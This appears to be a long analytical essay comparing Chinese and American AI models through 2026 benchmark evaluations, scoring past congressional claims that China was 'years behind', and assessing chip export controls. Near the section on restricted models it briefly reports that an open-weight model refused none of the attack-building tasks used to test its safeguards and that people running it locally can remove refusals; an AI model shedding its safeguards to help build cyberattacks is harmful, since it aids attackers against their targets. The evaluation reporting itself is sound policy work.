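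The ECI would probably show a longer lag, as it did for K3, where the difference was more than three months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company made the model by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Such training helps most with coding and agent work, which carry a lot of weight in the Artificial Analysis index. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents and one of the index's ten components, Moonshot reported 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro, 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro also needs a lot of text to get its results, producing 150 million tokens on the index's tests against a median of 87 million for comparable models.

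Kimi K3.1 Pro became an open-weight model only on November 4, the release date Moonshot AI had promised, when its weights were available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Moonshot's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page there lists 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) had expected the model to take the open-weight lead, ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

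The gap in December is less clear. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. The score shouldn't have dropped from 55 unless Artificial Analysis changed the index or the figure is for a different reasoning setting. Those numbers also closely resemble the ones from before K3.1 Pro came out, when the best open-weight model was 12 points below Opus 5.5's 58, so EconoTimes may have mixed up two models. The article does confirm one of Moonshot's claims, reporting that Artificial Analysis measured 67.2 percent on Terminal-Bench, slightly above the company's own figure. It also gives a 93-day lag on a newer scale called the Progress Index, but doesn't name the American model that K3.1 Pro matched.

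### CAISI's first two evaluations

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested Chinese models since 2025 using both public and private tests. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, compared R1, R1-0528 and DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models on 19 tests. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every one. The difference was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. These are some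 of the scores from that second evaluation, in percent:

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

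DeepSeek's V3.1, released in August 2025, beat the three-month-old Opus 4 in mathematics and narrowly beat it in science, but scored 12 points lower in software repair. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5, which was also three months old, on the same mathematics test, but solved 40 percent of the hacking tasks compared with GPT-5's 73.5 percent.

CAISI measured R1 at 25.4 percent on SWE-bench, while DeepSeek had reported 49.2 percent on the same test. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and limits on text length. These differences may not lower every model's score equally, so the setup could affect how models rank as well as what they score.

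### The eight-month estimate

CAISI's best-known estimate is that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months, which it reported on May 1 (CAISI, 2026). V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, suggesting a lag of about two months, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5.

CAISI ran nine tests in five fields. Two were held out, meaning developers could not have trained on the questions. One was PortBench, a test CAISI built in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

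To combine the results, CAISI applied the ECI's formula to single tasks rather than whole tests. It left out the formula's slope, which meant assuming that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. It then converted the capabilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the newest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. Using 35 models and 16 tests, CAISI fitted one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, and found them roughly eight months apart.

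This result depends heavily on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them. CAISI weighted each field equally, so in the V4 evaluation the three mathematics tests together counted no more than the single test in hacking or the single test in abstract reasoning. V4 scored at least 96 percent on all three mathematics tests but did badly in the other two fields. It scored 32 percent in hacking, against 71 for GPT-5.5, and 46 percent on the abstract reasoning puzzles, against 79. The hacking score was an estimate from a subset of the tasks. Someone who needs a model for science or mathematics could fairly say that eight months overstates the lag. CAISI answers any charge of cherry-picking by saying that it committed to its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek selected the tests in its own report.

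CAISI may also have underestimated what V4 can do. It ran every model in the same basic agent program and capped the text each could use at one million weighted tokens per task for PortBench and hacking, and half that for SWE-bench. Equal caps put V4 at a disadvantage if models are compared by cost, because its tokens are much cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated that a long hacking attempt cost $1.19 with V4 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so a user could make about 70 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but GPQA is a question-and-answer test, so it doesn't measure how well the agent program suited V4.

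The held-out tests are the best argument for CAISI's estimate. On the public SWE-bench, V4 scored 74 percent, five points behind Opus 4.6 at 79. On the held-out PortBench, it scored 44 percent, 16 points behind Opus at 60. PortBench may be harder, but the gap would also be wider there if DeepSeek had trained heavily on tasks resembling SWE-bench. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench to find out which explanation is right.

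CAISI's neutrality is also in question. NIST assigns it to help ensure American dominance of international standards, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason for other evaluators to repeat its tests. The ECI offers a partial check. Kimi K2.6, which came out in the month CAISI tested V4, was five to 6.4 months behind on that index. Eight months is probably near the top of the plausible range for spring 2026, and DeepSeek's two months is well below it.

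CAISI's own estimate of the lag soon fell. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released on June 16, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old. Some of this improvement may come from a change in the tests. The GLM-5.2 results omit ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, and GLM-5.2 scored no better than V4 on PortBench.

### Mathematics, coding, agent work and hacking

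CAISI's July assessment gives the clearest comparison by field. It includes Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had shared only with selected organizations. All scores are percentages.

| Test | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
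| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting whole programs) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building working attacks) | not tested | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All the models in the contest mathematics row score close to the maximum, so the row doesn't measure how far apart they are. Harder problems still separate the models, as K3's result on FrontierMath showed.

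In coding, the gap depends on the length of the job and whether the test is public. K3 led all models on an arena for building attractive web pages and shared the lead with Fable 5 in writing fast low-level code for AI chips, scaling01 reported. Chip code is easy to practice through reinforcement learning because a program can time it automatically. The gap appears larger on long jobs without a well-known public test. On CAISI's PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 and significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. That result contradicts Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which reported that GLM-5.2 rivaled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the cost. It also contradicts Z.ai, which placed its own model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

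The absolute differences are largest in hacking, but the lag in months is no longer than in other fields. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. UK AISI, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, found a similar lag on short tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks and found GLM-5.2 comparable to models four months older and V4 to one five months older. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best American model for hacking in its day.

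UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lag did shrink for GLM-5.2, but V4's result on the long attack falls outside the new range. The institute says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did little to tune its setup for them.

A Chinese model can score far below the best American models even when it lags them by only a short time, because American models' hacking ability jumped in spring 2026. For example, a Chinese model that matches the best American models of February can be far below those of April. UK AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

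Kimi K3 was an early test of that, and it fell well short. The two institutes assessed it jointly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never achieved the test's most serious outcome, an attack that lets the intruder run any code on the target, in 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in an average of 20.

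K3 did better on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result doesn't prove that K3 could break into a well-run company. But K3 can occasionally complete the attack despite its lower average, which matters because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

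The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in hacking. This is plausible, since a lab that trains on American models' answers will get few useful examples on subjects those models refuse to discuss. But the explanation is still a guess, and Moonshot attributes K3's progress mainly to its own architecture.

### Models that the public cannot use

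Mythos Preview had no public release, so it was missing from most comparisons in spring 2026. Leaving it out hardly affects the backward-looking lag. For example, scaling01 points out that K3 was so far behind Mythos Preview that including Mythos Preview didn't change K3's lag.

The score gap depends heavily on whether Mythos Preview is counted. When Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, the best American model on general sale was GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 6.1 ECI points ahead. Mythos Preview, with an estimated score of 161, was 9.4 points ahead. The extra 3.3 points equal almost three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Much of this difference disappeared three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro with a score of 159.4.

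Restricted models matter most when forecasting the lag. For example, scaling01 estimates that China will take 11 months to match Mythos Preview. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, reach that model's level in late December 2026, a lag of a little under nine months. K3.1 Pro may already have come close, since it outscored Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, but that index favors K3.1 Pro's strengths.

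Completely unreleased models are harder to account for, because outsiders often don't know they exist. In July scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding them back because the legal position of such powerful models was uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Fable 5.1 was available by late October. These dates are consistent with the suspicion, but the labs could also have finished training in August. Either way, K3's third place in July partly reflected the timing of American releases.

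Restrictions on access to American models can also narrow the gap that users experience. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that GLM-5.2 came out one day after the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. A foreign company choosing a model that week had to compare GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 rather than with the best American models.

The same is true of anyone looking for help with a cyberattack. CAISI tested the hacking ability of American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, to find the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get versions that block many hacking requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, and people who run it on their own computers can remove any refusals it has.

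## Were the "years behind" claims right?

The claims were mostly wrong if "years" means at least two. Chinese labs took about 14 months to match GPT-4, so the 2023 claims that China was years behind were right only if that counts as "years". Forecasts that the United States would stay ahead have been more accurate, partly because any lead makes them true. An earlier and much less famous DeepSeek model had exposed the mistaken estimates before R1, which usually gets the credit.

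### The scoring rule

The standard for judging these claims has to come before the verdicts, because anyone who knows how events turned out can choose one that makes a speaker look right or wrong. The same standard has to apply to claims of a large gap and claims of a small gap.

1. Each claim gets a verdict only on the kind of gap the speaker meant. Tests of language models can't settle a claim about chips, research papers or military use. If the meaning is unclear, the claim gets no verdict.
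2. The benchmark is the best American model on release on the day of the statement. The lag runs from that model's release to the release of the first Chinese model that matches it.
3. The deciding evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with Epoch AI's own convention that scores within one point are equal. The scores below come from its figures for the end of 2025.
4. "Years" faces two thresholds, more than 12 months and then at least 24. A phrase such as "not far behind" faces the same two thresholds from the other side. A speaker who gave a number has to meet that number.
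5. A forecast gets its own verdict, separate from any nowcast in the same statement. If it has no end date, events can refute it but never finally confirm it, so the best it can get is "holding".

The 24-month threshold is closer to the ordinary meaning of "years behind", since "years" is plural. The lower threshold allows for a speaker who meant only that the gap was more than a year.

### "Years, not months"

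When Ding addressed senators on September 19, 2023, the best American model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on March 14. According to Epoch AI, a Chinese model first matched GPT-4 in May 2024, when DeepSeek released V2. V2 scores 125.5, compared with 125.8 for GPT-4. The lag was therefore 14 months, long enough to make "years, not months" true at the first threshold but ten months too short for the second.

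The conclusion at 24 months is the more certain of the two. GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 118.6 to 130.4, and V2's is almost as uncertain, so a Chinese model may have matched GPT-4 before or after May. But R1's whole range, 136.9 to 141.2, is above GPT-4's, so a Chinese lab had almost certainly passed GPT-4 within 22 months.

The verdict at 12 months could easily be wrong, because Epoch AI's table has no scores for some Chinese models that might have matched GPT-4 sooner. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, released on February 4, 2024, less than 11 months after GPT-4, has no score. Baidu, the one Chinese company Schmidt named to the House, isn't in the table. Adding the missing scores could only make the first match earlier, so 14 months is more likely to be too long than too short.

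Ding may instead have meant that Chinese labs would need years from the day he spoke. If so, he was wrong at both thresholds, because V2 came out less than eight months later.

The backward-looking lag (the age of the American model that the best Chinese model equals) cannot show whether the claims were right. The best Chinese model with a score on the day of the hearing was Baichuan2-13B, at 100.2. Meta's LLaMA-65B had scored 108.8 in February 2023, so the lag was at least seven months. It could have been ten months or three years, because the index has no scores for the American models of 2020 to 2022 that Baichuan2-13B might have equaled. Even the lower bound depends heavily on the exact date, because five days later Alibaba released a version of Qwen-14B, which scores 111.8, above LLaMA-65B.

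"More than a year" would have been a good estimate. "Years" overstated the lag, though not wildly.

### Forecasts that the lead would last

Ding's forecast that the American lead "should endure" has held for more than three years. According to Epoch AI, no Chinese model had passed the score of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, by the end of that year. Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July 2026. Michael Horowitz, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, also judged in its *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that American models remained ahead, though he thought whether they were ahead was the wrong question.

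This forecast was easy to get right because any lead, whether 14 months or two weeks, would satisfy it. The lead has since shrunk a great deal. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that earlier estimates of 12 to 14 months have given way to roughly two or three. The ECI shows a smaller drop, to between four and eight months for most Chinese flagships. Ding didn't say that a lead of years would endure, which would have been false, but a senator who heard "years, not months" and "should endure" in the same testimony might have expected it.

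Toner's claim that China was "far from being poised to overtake" the United States had no end date either. "Poised" suggests something close at hand, so a year or two is a fair period for testing it. Her claim has held so far, because no Chinese model led the ECI in September 2025, a year after she testified, or in the results available for September 2026.

The word "far" is harder to defend. When she testified, the best American models were o1-preview and o1-mini, released five days earlier. DeepSeek's R1 surpassed both about four months later. That doesn't refute her forecast, but "far" would have misled anyone who took it to describe the gap between the two countries' models.

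### Russell on quality

In July 2023, Russell said that Chinese systems were not nearly as good as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. His claim was about quality, so the length of the lag doesn't show whether he was right. The index has scores for two of those companies' models from the time, 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 119.1 for Anthropic's Claude 2.

The only Chinese model with a score by then was Baichuan-7B, at 85.6, but it is a small model and poorly represents the best that China had. Yi-34B, which the startup 01.AI released more than three months after the hearing, is a fairer test. It scored 117.3, higher than any earlier Chinese model in the table but slightly below Claude 2 and 8.5 points below GPT-4. If a model from November couldn't match GPT-4, a Chinese model from July probably couldn't either. Judging by the models that have scores, Russell was right.

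"Copycat" is a claim about originality, which capability tests can't settle. Yi, a model from 01.AI, gives the claim some support. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang (2023) called Yi a "rebadged" version of the architecture of Meta's LLaMA. But an architecture is a model's design, and most of a model's ability comes from training. Yi-34B scored almost four points higher than Meta's Llama 2-70B, which has twice as many parameters, so 01.AI did more than rename Meta's model.

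Russell was also less dismissive than the word suggests. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he went on to say that he didn't think anywhere else was "in the same league as those three", apparently meaning the United States, the United Kingdom and China. He also said Chinese labs weren't really close in reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 came close 18 months later, but he had only been describing where the labs stood at the time of the hearing.

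### Raimondo's and Schmidt's numbers

Raimondo's December 2023 estimate of a "couple of years" is too high if she meant AI models. OpenAI had just released GPT-4 Turbo, but only its April 2024 version has a score, 127.2. The first Chinese model to reach that level was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, about ten months after GPT-4 Turbo's first release. Measured against the original GPT-4, the lag is 14 months, which is also well short of two years. If she meant chips, these figures don't show whether she was right.

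Schmidt's 2024 estimate of "two to three years" was further off. Chinese labs matched GPT-4o in about four months. DeepSeek's V3 matched o1-preview after three and a half months, though the V3 score used here partly reflects a March 2025 update. Chinese labs matched every American model that took the lead in 2024 within a year, so his estimate was too long no matter when in 2024 he gave it. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, was matched in 14 months, ten months less than the low end of his range.

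Both speakers had better access to inside information than most witnesses, but their claims were less accurate than those of Russell, who gave no number. The scoring method partly explains this, because a number is easier to refute than a verbal description.

### Claims that the gap was small

Wang's statement in February 2024 that China had "meaningfully caught up" was premature if he meant language models. The best Chinese model with a score was still Yi-34B, 8.5 points below GPT-4, which was by then 11 months old. Qwen1.5-72B also came out that February and could support his claim if it was much better than Yi-34B, but it has no score. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 three months later. Two months before his February statement, Wang (2023) told senators in *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* that he would discuss how the United States could "maintain its leadership role" in AI.

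His earlier claim that the United States had "clearly raced ahead" in language models was right, because no Chinese model with a score matched GPT-4 until almost ten months after that summer. His own evidence was weaker. He told the subcommittee that Americans had invented ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the transformer, the design underlying both, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Hearing, 118 Congress*. This shows who invented the technology rather than who was ahead at the time.

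Schmidt's "not that far ahead" from March 2023 gets no verdict, because he may have been talking about chips. If he meant language models, the claim would pass at both thresholds. He spoke six days before GPT-4 came out, when the benchmark was GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Yi-34B matched GPT-3.5 in November 2023, a lag of 11 months. If he had spoken a week later, the benchmark would have been GPT-4, with a lag of 14 months, and the claim would have failed at the lower threshold. The score for GPT-3.5 comes from later versions, so the original may have been weaker and the true lag shorter.

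Model tests can't show whether Murdick or Lucas was right, because Murdick's "never far behind" covered Chinese AI as a whole and Lucas's "this gap is narrowing" rested on university papers. Lucas's remark would have been wrong about language models that summer, because no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4 and the lag in time was still growing.

Hannas and Chang, who worked at CSET and had previously managed the collection of Chinese scientific material for the CIA, argued that the gap was small. They submitted their statement to one of the closed AI forums that Senate leaders held in 2023, rather than to a committee. It responded to the *Foreign Affairs* article by Toner, Xiao and Ding, which put China years behind. One of the statement's main pieces of evidence was a report from April 2023, two months before the article, in which Ding and Xiao had written that the performance of top Chinese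 models was "not far behind" the best in the West.

Hannas and Chang quoted only part of the sentence, which may have been qualified elsewhere. Still, senators received two nearly opposite summaries of the same research within three months. A lag of 14 months is too short for "years" in the usual sense and rather long for "not far behind". If "not far behind" means within 24 months, the claim was correct on the day of the forum, December 6, 2023. If it means within 12 months, the claim was wrong when measured against GPT-4 but correct against GPT-4 Turbo.

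Hannas and Chang focused more on the lack of information about the gap than on its size. They estimated that the United States probably had fewer than 100 analysts with the language skills to follow Chinese science and technology, while China had about 100,000 people following foreign work. They asked for a national center to track rivals' progress from public sources. The missing scores for 2023 support their complaint, because even with three years of hindsight, the best public index doesn't show how old an American model China had matched on the day Ding testified.

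### What R1 refutes

Many commentators made some version of the same argument: R1 nearly matched o1 in January 2025, so China was only months behind, and the people who had said "years" were wrong. A piece in The Spectator Australia argued that new technical leads would last "months or even weeks, not years". *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post written for an online community that values careful reasoning, collected members' predictions and called for accountability for the ones that failed.

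If a witness had said in 2023 that China would still be at least two years behind in 2025, the forecast would have been wrong, because DeepSeek's R1 beat o1-preview, a model released four months earlier. Other estimates from the months after R1 also put the lag at under two years. In May 2025, Recorded Future (2025), a security company, estimated it at about three to six months, using public ratings based on users' votes.

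The argument fails when people turn it on a nowcast from 16 months earlier, because Chinese labs could have closed a real gap in the meantime. How fast would they have had to move? Suppose China is $L_0$ months behind at the start and $L_1$ months behind after $T$ months. In that time it has covered $T + L_0 - L_1$ months of American progress, so its speed relative to the United States is

$$\frac{T + L_0 - L_1}{T}.$$

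R1 came out 16 months after Ding's testimony ($T$) and was 4.3 months behind the United States ($L_1$) if the comparison is with o1-preview. To reach that point, China would have needed to move 1.6 times as fast as the United States if it started 14 months behind, 2.2 times as fast if it started 24 months behind, and three times as fast if it started 36 months behind.

These speeds are high but not absurd, since a follower can copy published methods and learn from others' mistakes. The best Chinese score rose by about eight points in the six months between Yi-34B (November 2023) and V2 (May 2024). The American frontier was rising by about six points a year, so Chinese labs were improving roughly 2.7 times as fast. Both Chinese scores are uncertain and six months is a short period, but the comparison shows that R1's closeness to o1 is compatible with a two-year lag in September 2023.

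R1 came out 22 months after GPT-4 and was clearly better, so the lag behind GPT-4 must have been less than two years. V2 had shown this eight months earlier but got far less attention. A staff member checking the claims in the summer of 2024 could have told the Intelligence Committee that "years" looked too long.

After R1, the essay *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week* said that the United States was significantly ahead when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but that the gap had eroded rapidly over the next two years. On this account, the belief that China was far behind had once been right but was out of date by early 2025. At Davos that January, Wang called DeepSeek's models "roughly on par with the best American models", according to Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025). This was much closer to the truth than his "caught up" claim a year earlier,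 though R1 was still three points below o1 on the index.

R1 didn't prove that long leads were impossible either. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S* (Lim, 2025) reported CSIS's view that expecting a lead of "more than a year or two" was unrealistic. The 14-month lead of 2023 would have been within that limit.

None of the witnesses covered here told Congress outright that China would stay years behind. R1 therefore contradicted lawmakers' and investors' impression more than anything in the testimony. Forecasts about the effect of chip controls are a separate matter.

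### The verdicts

The last column uses the backward-looking lag. It gives a range because the best Chinese model usually scored between two American ones.

| Statement | Verdict | Reason | With the backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, March 2023: "not that far ahead" | Cannot be scored | May have meant chips | Cannot be scored |
| Lucas, June 2023: "this gap is narrowing" | Cannot be scored | Concerned research papers | Cannot be scored |
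| Murdick, June 2023: "never far behind" | Cannot be scored | Concerned all of AI | Cannot be scored |
| Wang, July 2023: "clearly raced ahead" | True | GPT-4 had no Chinese match until May 2024 | True |
| Wang, July 2023: data for military AI "a jump ball" | Cannot be scored | Concerned military data, not the quality of models | Cannot be scored |
| Kitchen, July 2023: advantage may be shifting to the US | Cannot be scored | Too hedged to fail | Cannot be scored |
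| Russell, July 2023: Chinese systems not nearly as good | True | Even Yi-34B in November was 8.5 points below GPT-4 | Does not apply |
| Ding, September 2023: "years, not months" | True at 12 months, false at 24 | Lag of 14 months behind GPT-4 | Cannot be scored; at least 7 months |
| Ding, September 2023: lead "should endure" | Holding | No Chinese model has taken the lead | Holding |
| Raimondo, December 2023: "couple of years ahead" | False for models, cannot be scored for chips | Lag of 10 to 14 months | False for models; 9 to 13 months |
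| Hannas and Chang, December 2023: "not far behind" | True at 24 months, unclear at 12 | Lag of 10 to 14 months | True at 24 months, borderline at 12; 9 to 12 months |
| Wang, February 2024: "meaningfully caught up" | False for language models | No match for GPT-4 yet | False; 11 to 15 months |
| Schmidt, 2024: "two to three years" | False for models | No American leader stayed unmatched for two years | False; never above about 18 months |
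| Toner, September 2024: "far from being poised to overtake" | Holding | No Chinese model has taken the lead | Holding |
| Atkinson, September 2024: Chinese firms to replace most Western leaders | Cannot be scored yet | The decade ends in 2034 | Cannot be scored yet |
| USCC, November 2024: a lead will tip the balance of power | Cannot be scored | Concerned the stakes, not the gap | Cannot be scored |

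Changing the definition affects only a few verdicts. Ding's nowcast no longer gets a verdict, and "not far behind" does slightly better at the lower threshold. Raimondo's and Schmidt's claims about models are wrong under either definition, as is Wang's "caught up" claim. The choice between 12 and 24 months matters more, because the lag behind GPT-4 fell between the two.

### A small and selective sample

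Only nine of the 16 statements get a verdict, and only three of those, by Ding, Raimondo and Schmidt, give the lag in years. Judged by the 24-month standard, all three overestimated the lag. This may show that well-placed Americans tended to underrate Chinese labs, but three cases are weak evidence. Even if each speaker had been equally likely to guess too high or too low, all three would miss in the same direction one time in four. The speakers may also have influenced one another.

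In this sample, only one sentence of testimony supports the claim that witnesses told lawmakers China was years behind in AI models, because Raimondo and Schmidt gave their figures outside Congress.

The choice of quotations probably makes the testimony look less accurate than it was. People searching for old statements after R1's release found the ones that R1 seemed to prove wrong, and short phrases are easier to find and repeat than careful ones. People kept repeating "copycat systems" but not Russell's remark that put China in the top three. A proper count would take every statement about China's position in AI from a fixed list of hearings and have readers who didn't know the outcome decide what kind of gap each speaker meant.

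## Did chip export controls hold Chinese labs back?

The controls probably held Chinese labs back, but they seem to have limited how many models the labs could train and how many people they could serve more than the quality of their best models. V3 and R1 are a poor test of the controls because DeepSeek says it trained both on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Better evidence came in 2026, when Chinese labs were renting advanced chips abroad and the US government moved to stop them.

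### What officials and witnesses predicted

Raimondo made the boldest claim in December 2023, at the same defense forum where she said the United States was a couple of years ahead. "If we can deny them the chips they can't run the models," she told Defense News in an interview, not in testimony. She was talking about the Chinese military. Her claim depended on the United States denying China the chips, which it had not yet done, so DeepSeek's success doesn't refute it. She also admitted that this would be hard, because China could evade export controls better than any other adversary, which left her department playing "whack a mole". The bureau that runs the controls had the same $200 million budget as ten years earlier and twice as many license requests.

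Raimondo's claim was still too strong, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at eight bits each, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary eight-chip servers can hold the model. To stop an army from running V3 for a small team of analysts, the United States would have to keep almost every advanced chip out of China. The claim makes more sense for training a model or serving millions of users. ExecutiveGov's *Gina Raimondo on Permissible Sale of Nvidia's AI Chips to China* quotes a more careful version, in which she wanted to block the chips that "would enable China to train their frontier models".

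Her "couple of years" was probably about chips as well. In The Washington Times (2023), the remark comes just after she said America led the world in advanced semiconductor design. *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'* (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024) reported that she said the following April that Huawei's latest phone showed China was still behind in cutting-edge chips. Her view of chips has held up better than the estimates about models. Feith (2026), a former US official who supports the controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Huawei's newest AI chip still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022. China was therefore more than three years behind in chips when its best models were about five months behind.

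Ding listed the chip shortage as one cause of China's weakness in language models, but he didn't tell senators that export controls would keep China behind. He also said that Chinese groups could get around the controls by legally renting American chips, and a footnote cited a March 2023 Financial Times report that some were doing so. The US government took another three years to restrict the practice.

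Allen supported the controls but was the closest to a skeptic among these witnesses. He told the USCC in April 2023 that in theory they should "definitively hamper" China's progress in AI, but that Chinese evasion was "significant and growing". He thought chipmaking equipment would be the easiest to control, because it is large and expensive and needs a lot of servicing after the sale. China evaded the rules most flagrantly on chips. He said the bureau's analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Excel, and its main databases crashed routinely. He wanted Congress to add $44.6 million a year to the bureau's budget and warned that the remaining gaps might let China catch up.

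Allen's prediction was the most accurate of these, although he misidentified the main weakness in the export controls. Chinese companies had little need to evade the controls in 2023, because Nvidia could legally sell them a chip nearly as good as the banned ones.

Some supporters of the controls had a more modest goal. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told reporters that officials measured the American lead in months, according to ABC 17 News. He said restricting chips meant slowing other countries down while the United States kept going. Raimondo came to a similar view. Asia Times' *Outgoing Raimondo admits China chip war a 'fool's errand'* quotes her calling the controls "speed bumps" in an interview published on December 22, 2024. DeepSeek released V3 four days later, so V3 can't have changed her mind.

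### Where DeepSeek got its chips

DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought its first large stock of AI chips before the export controls existed. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 A100s, then the world's most advanced AI chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other companies in China had that many, all big technology firms.

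That stock alone could have trained V3. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 10,000 of them averaged a third of that speed, they would complete V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations in a little over five weeks. DeepSeek would have had much less compute left for experiments, and High-Flyer may have needed some of the chips for trading. But a perfect ban from October 2022 onward would still have left the company with enough chips for a final training run of V3's size.

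DeepSeek reported using H800s instead. Nvidia could sell those because US officials had misjudged how quickly it could respond to the 2022 rule. The officials expected Chinese buyers to be stuck with the V100, a much slower chip from 2017, while Nvidia spent years designing a legal alternative. But Nvidia's chips contain electrical fuses that let the company switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses to slow the A100's links to other chips, left its processing power unchanged, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering.

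Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't publish the revised rule until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year to October 31, 2023. Some of that money went on chips that few people use for AI, but a tenth of it would have bought 36,000 H800s at $25,000 each, about 18 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

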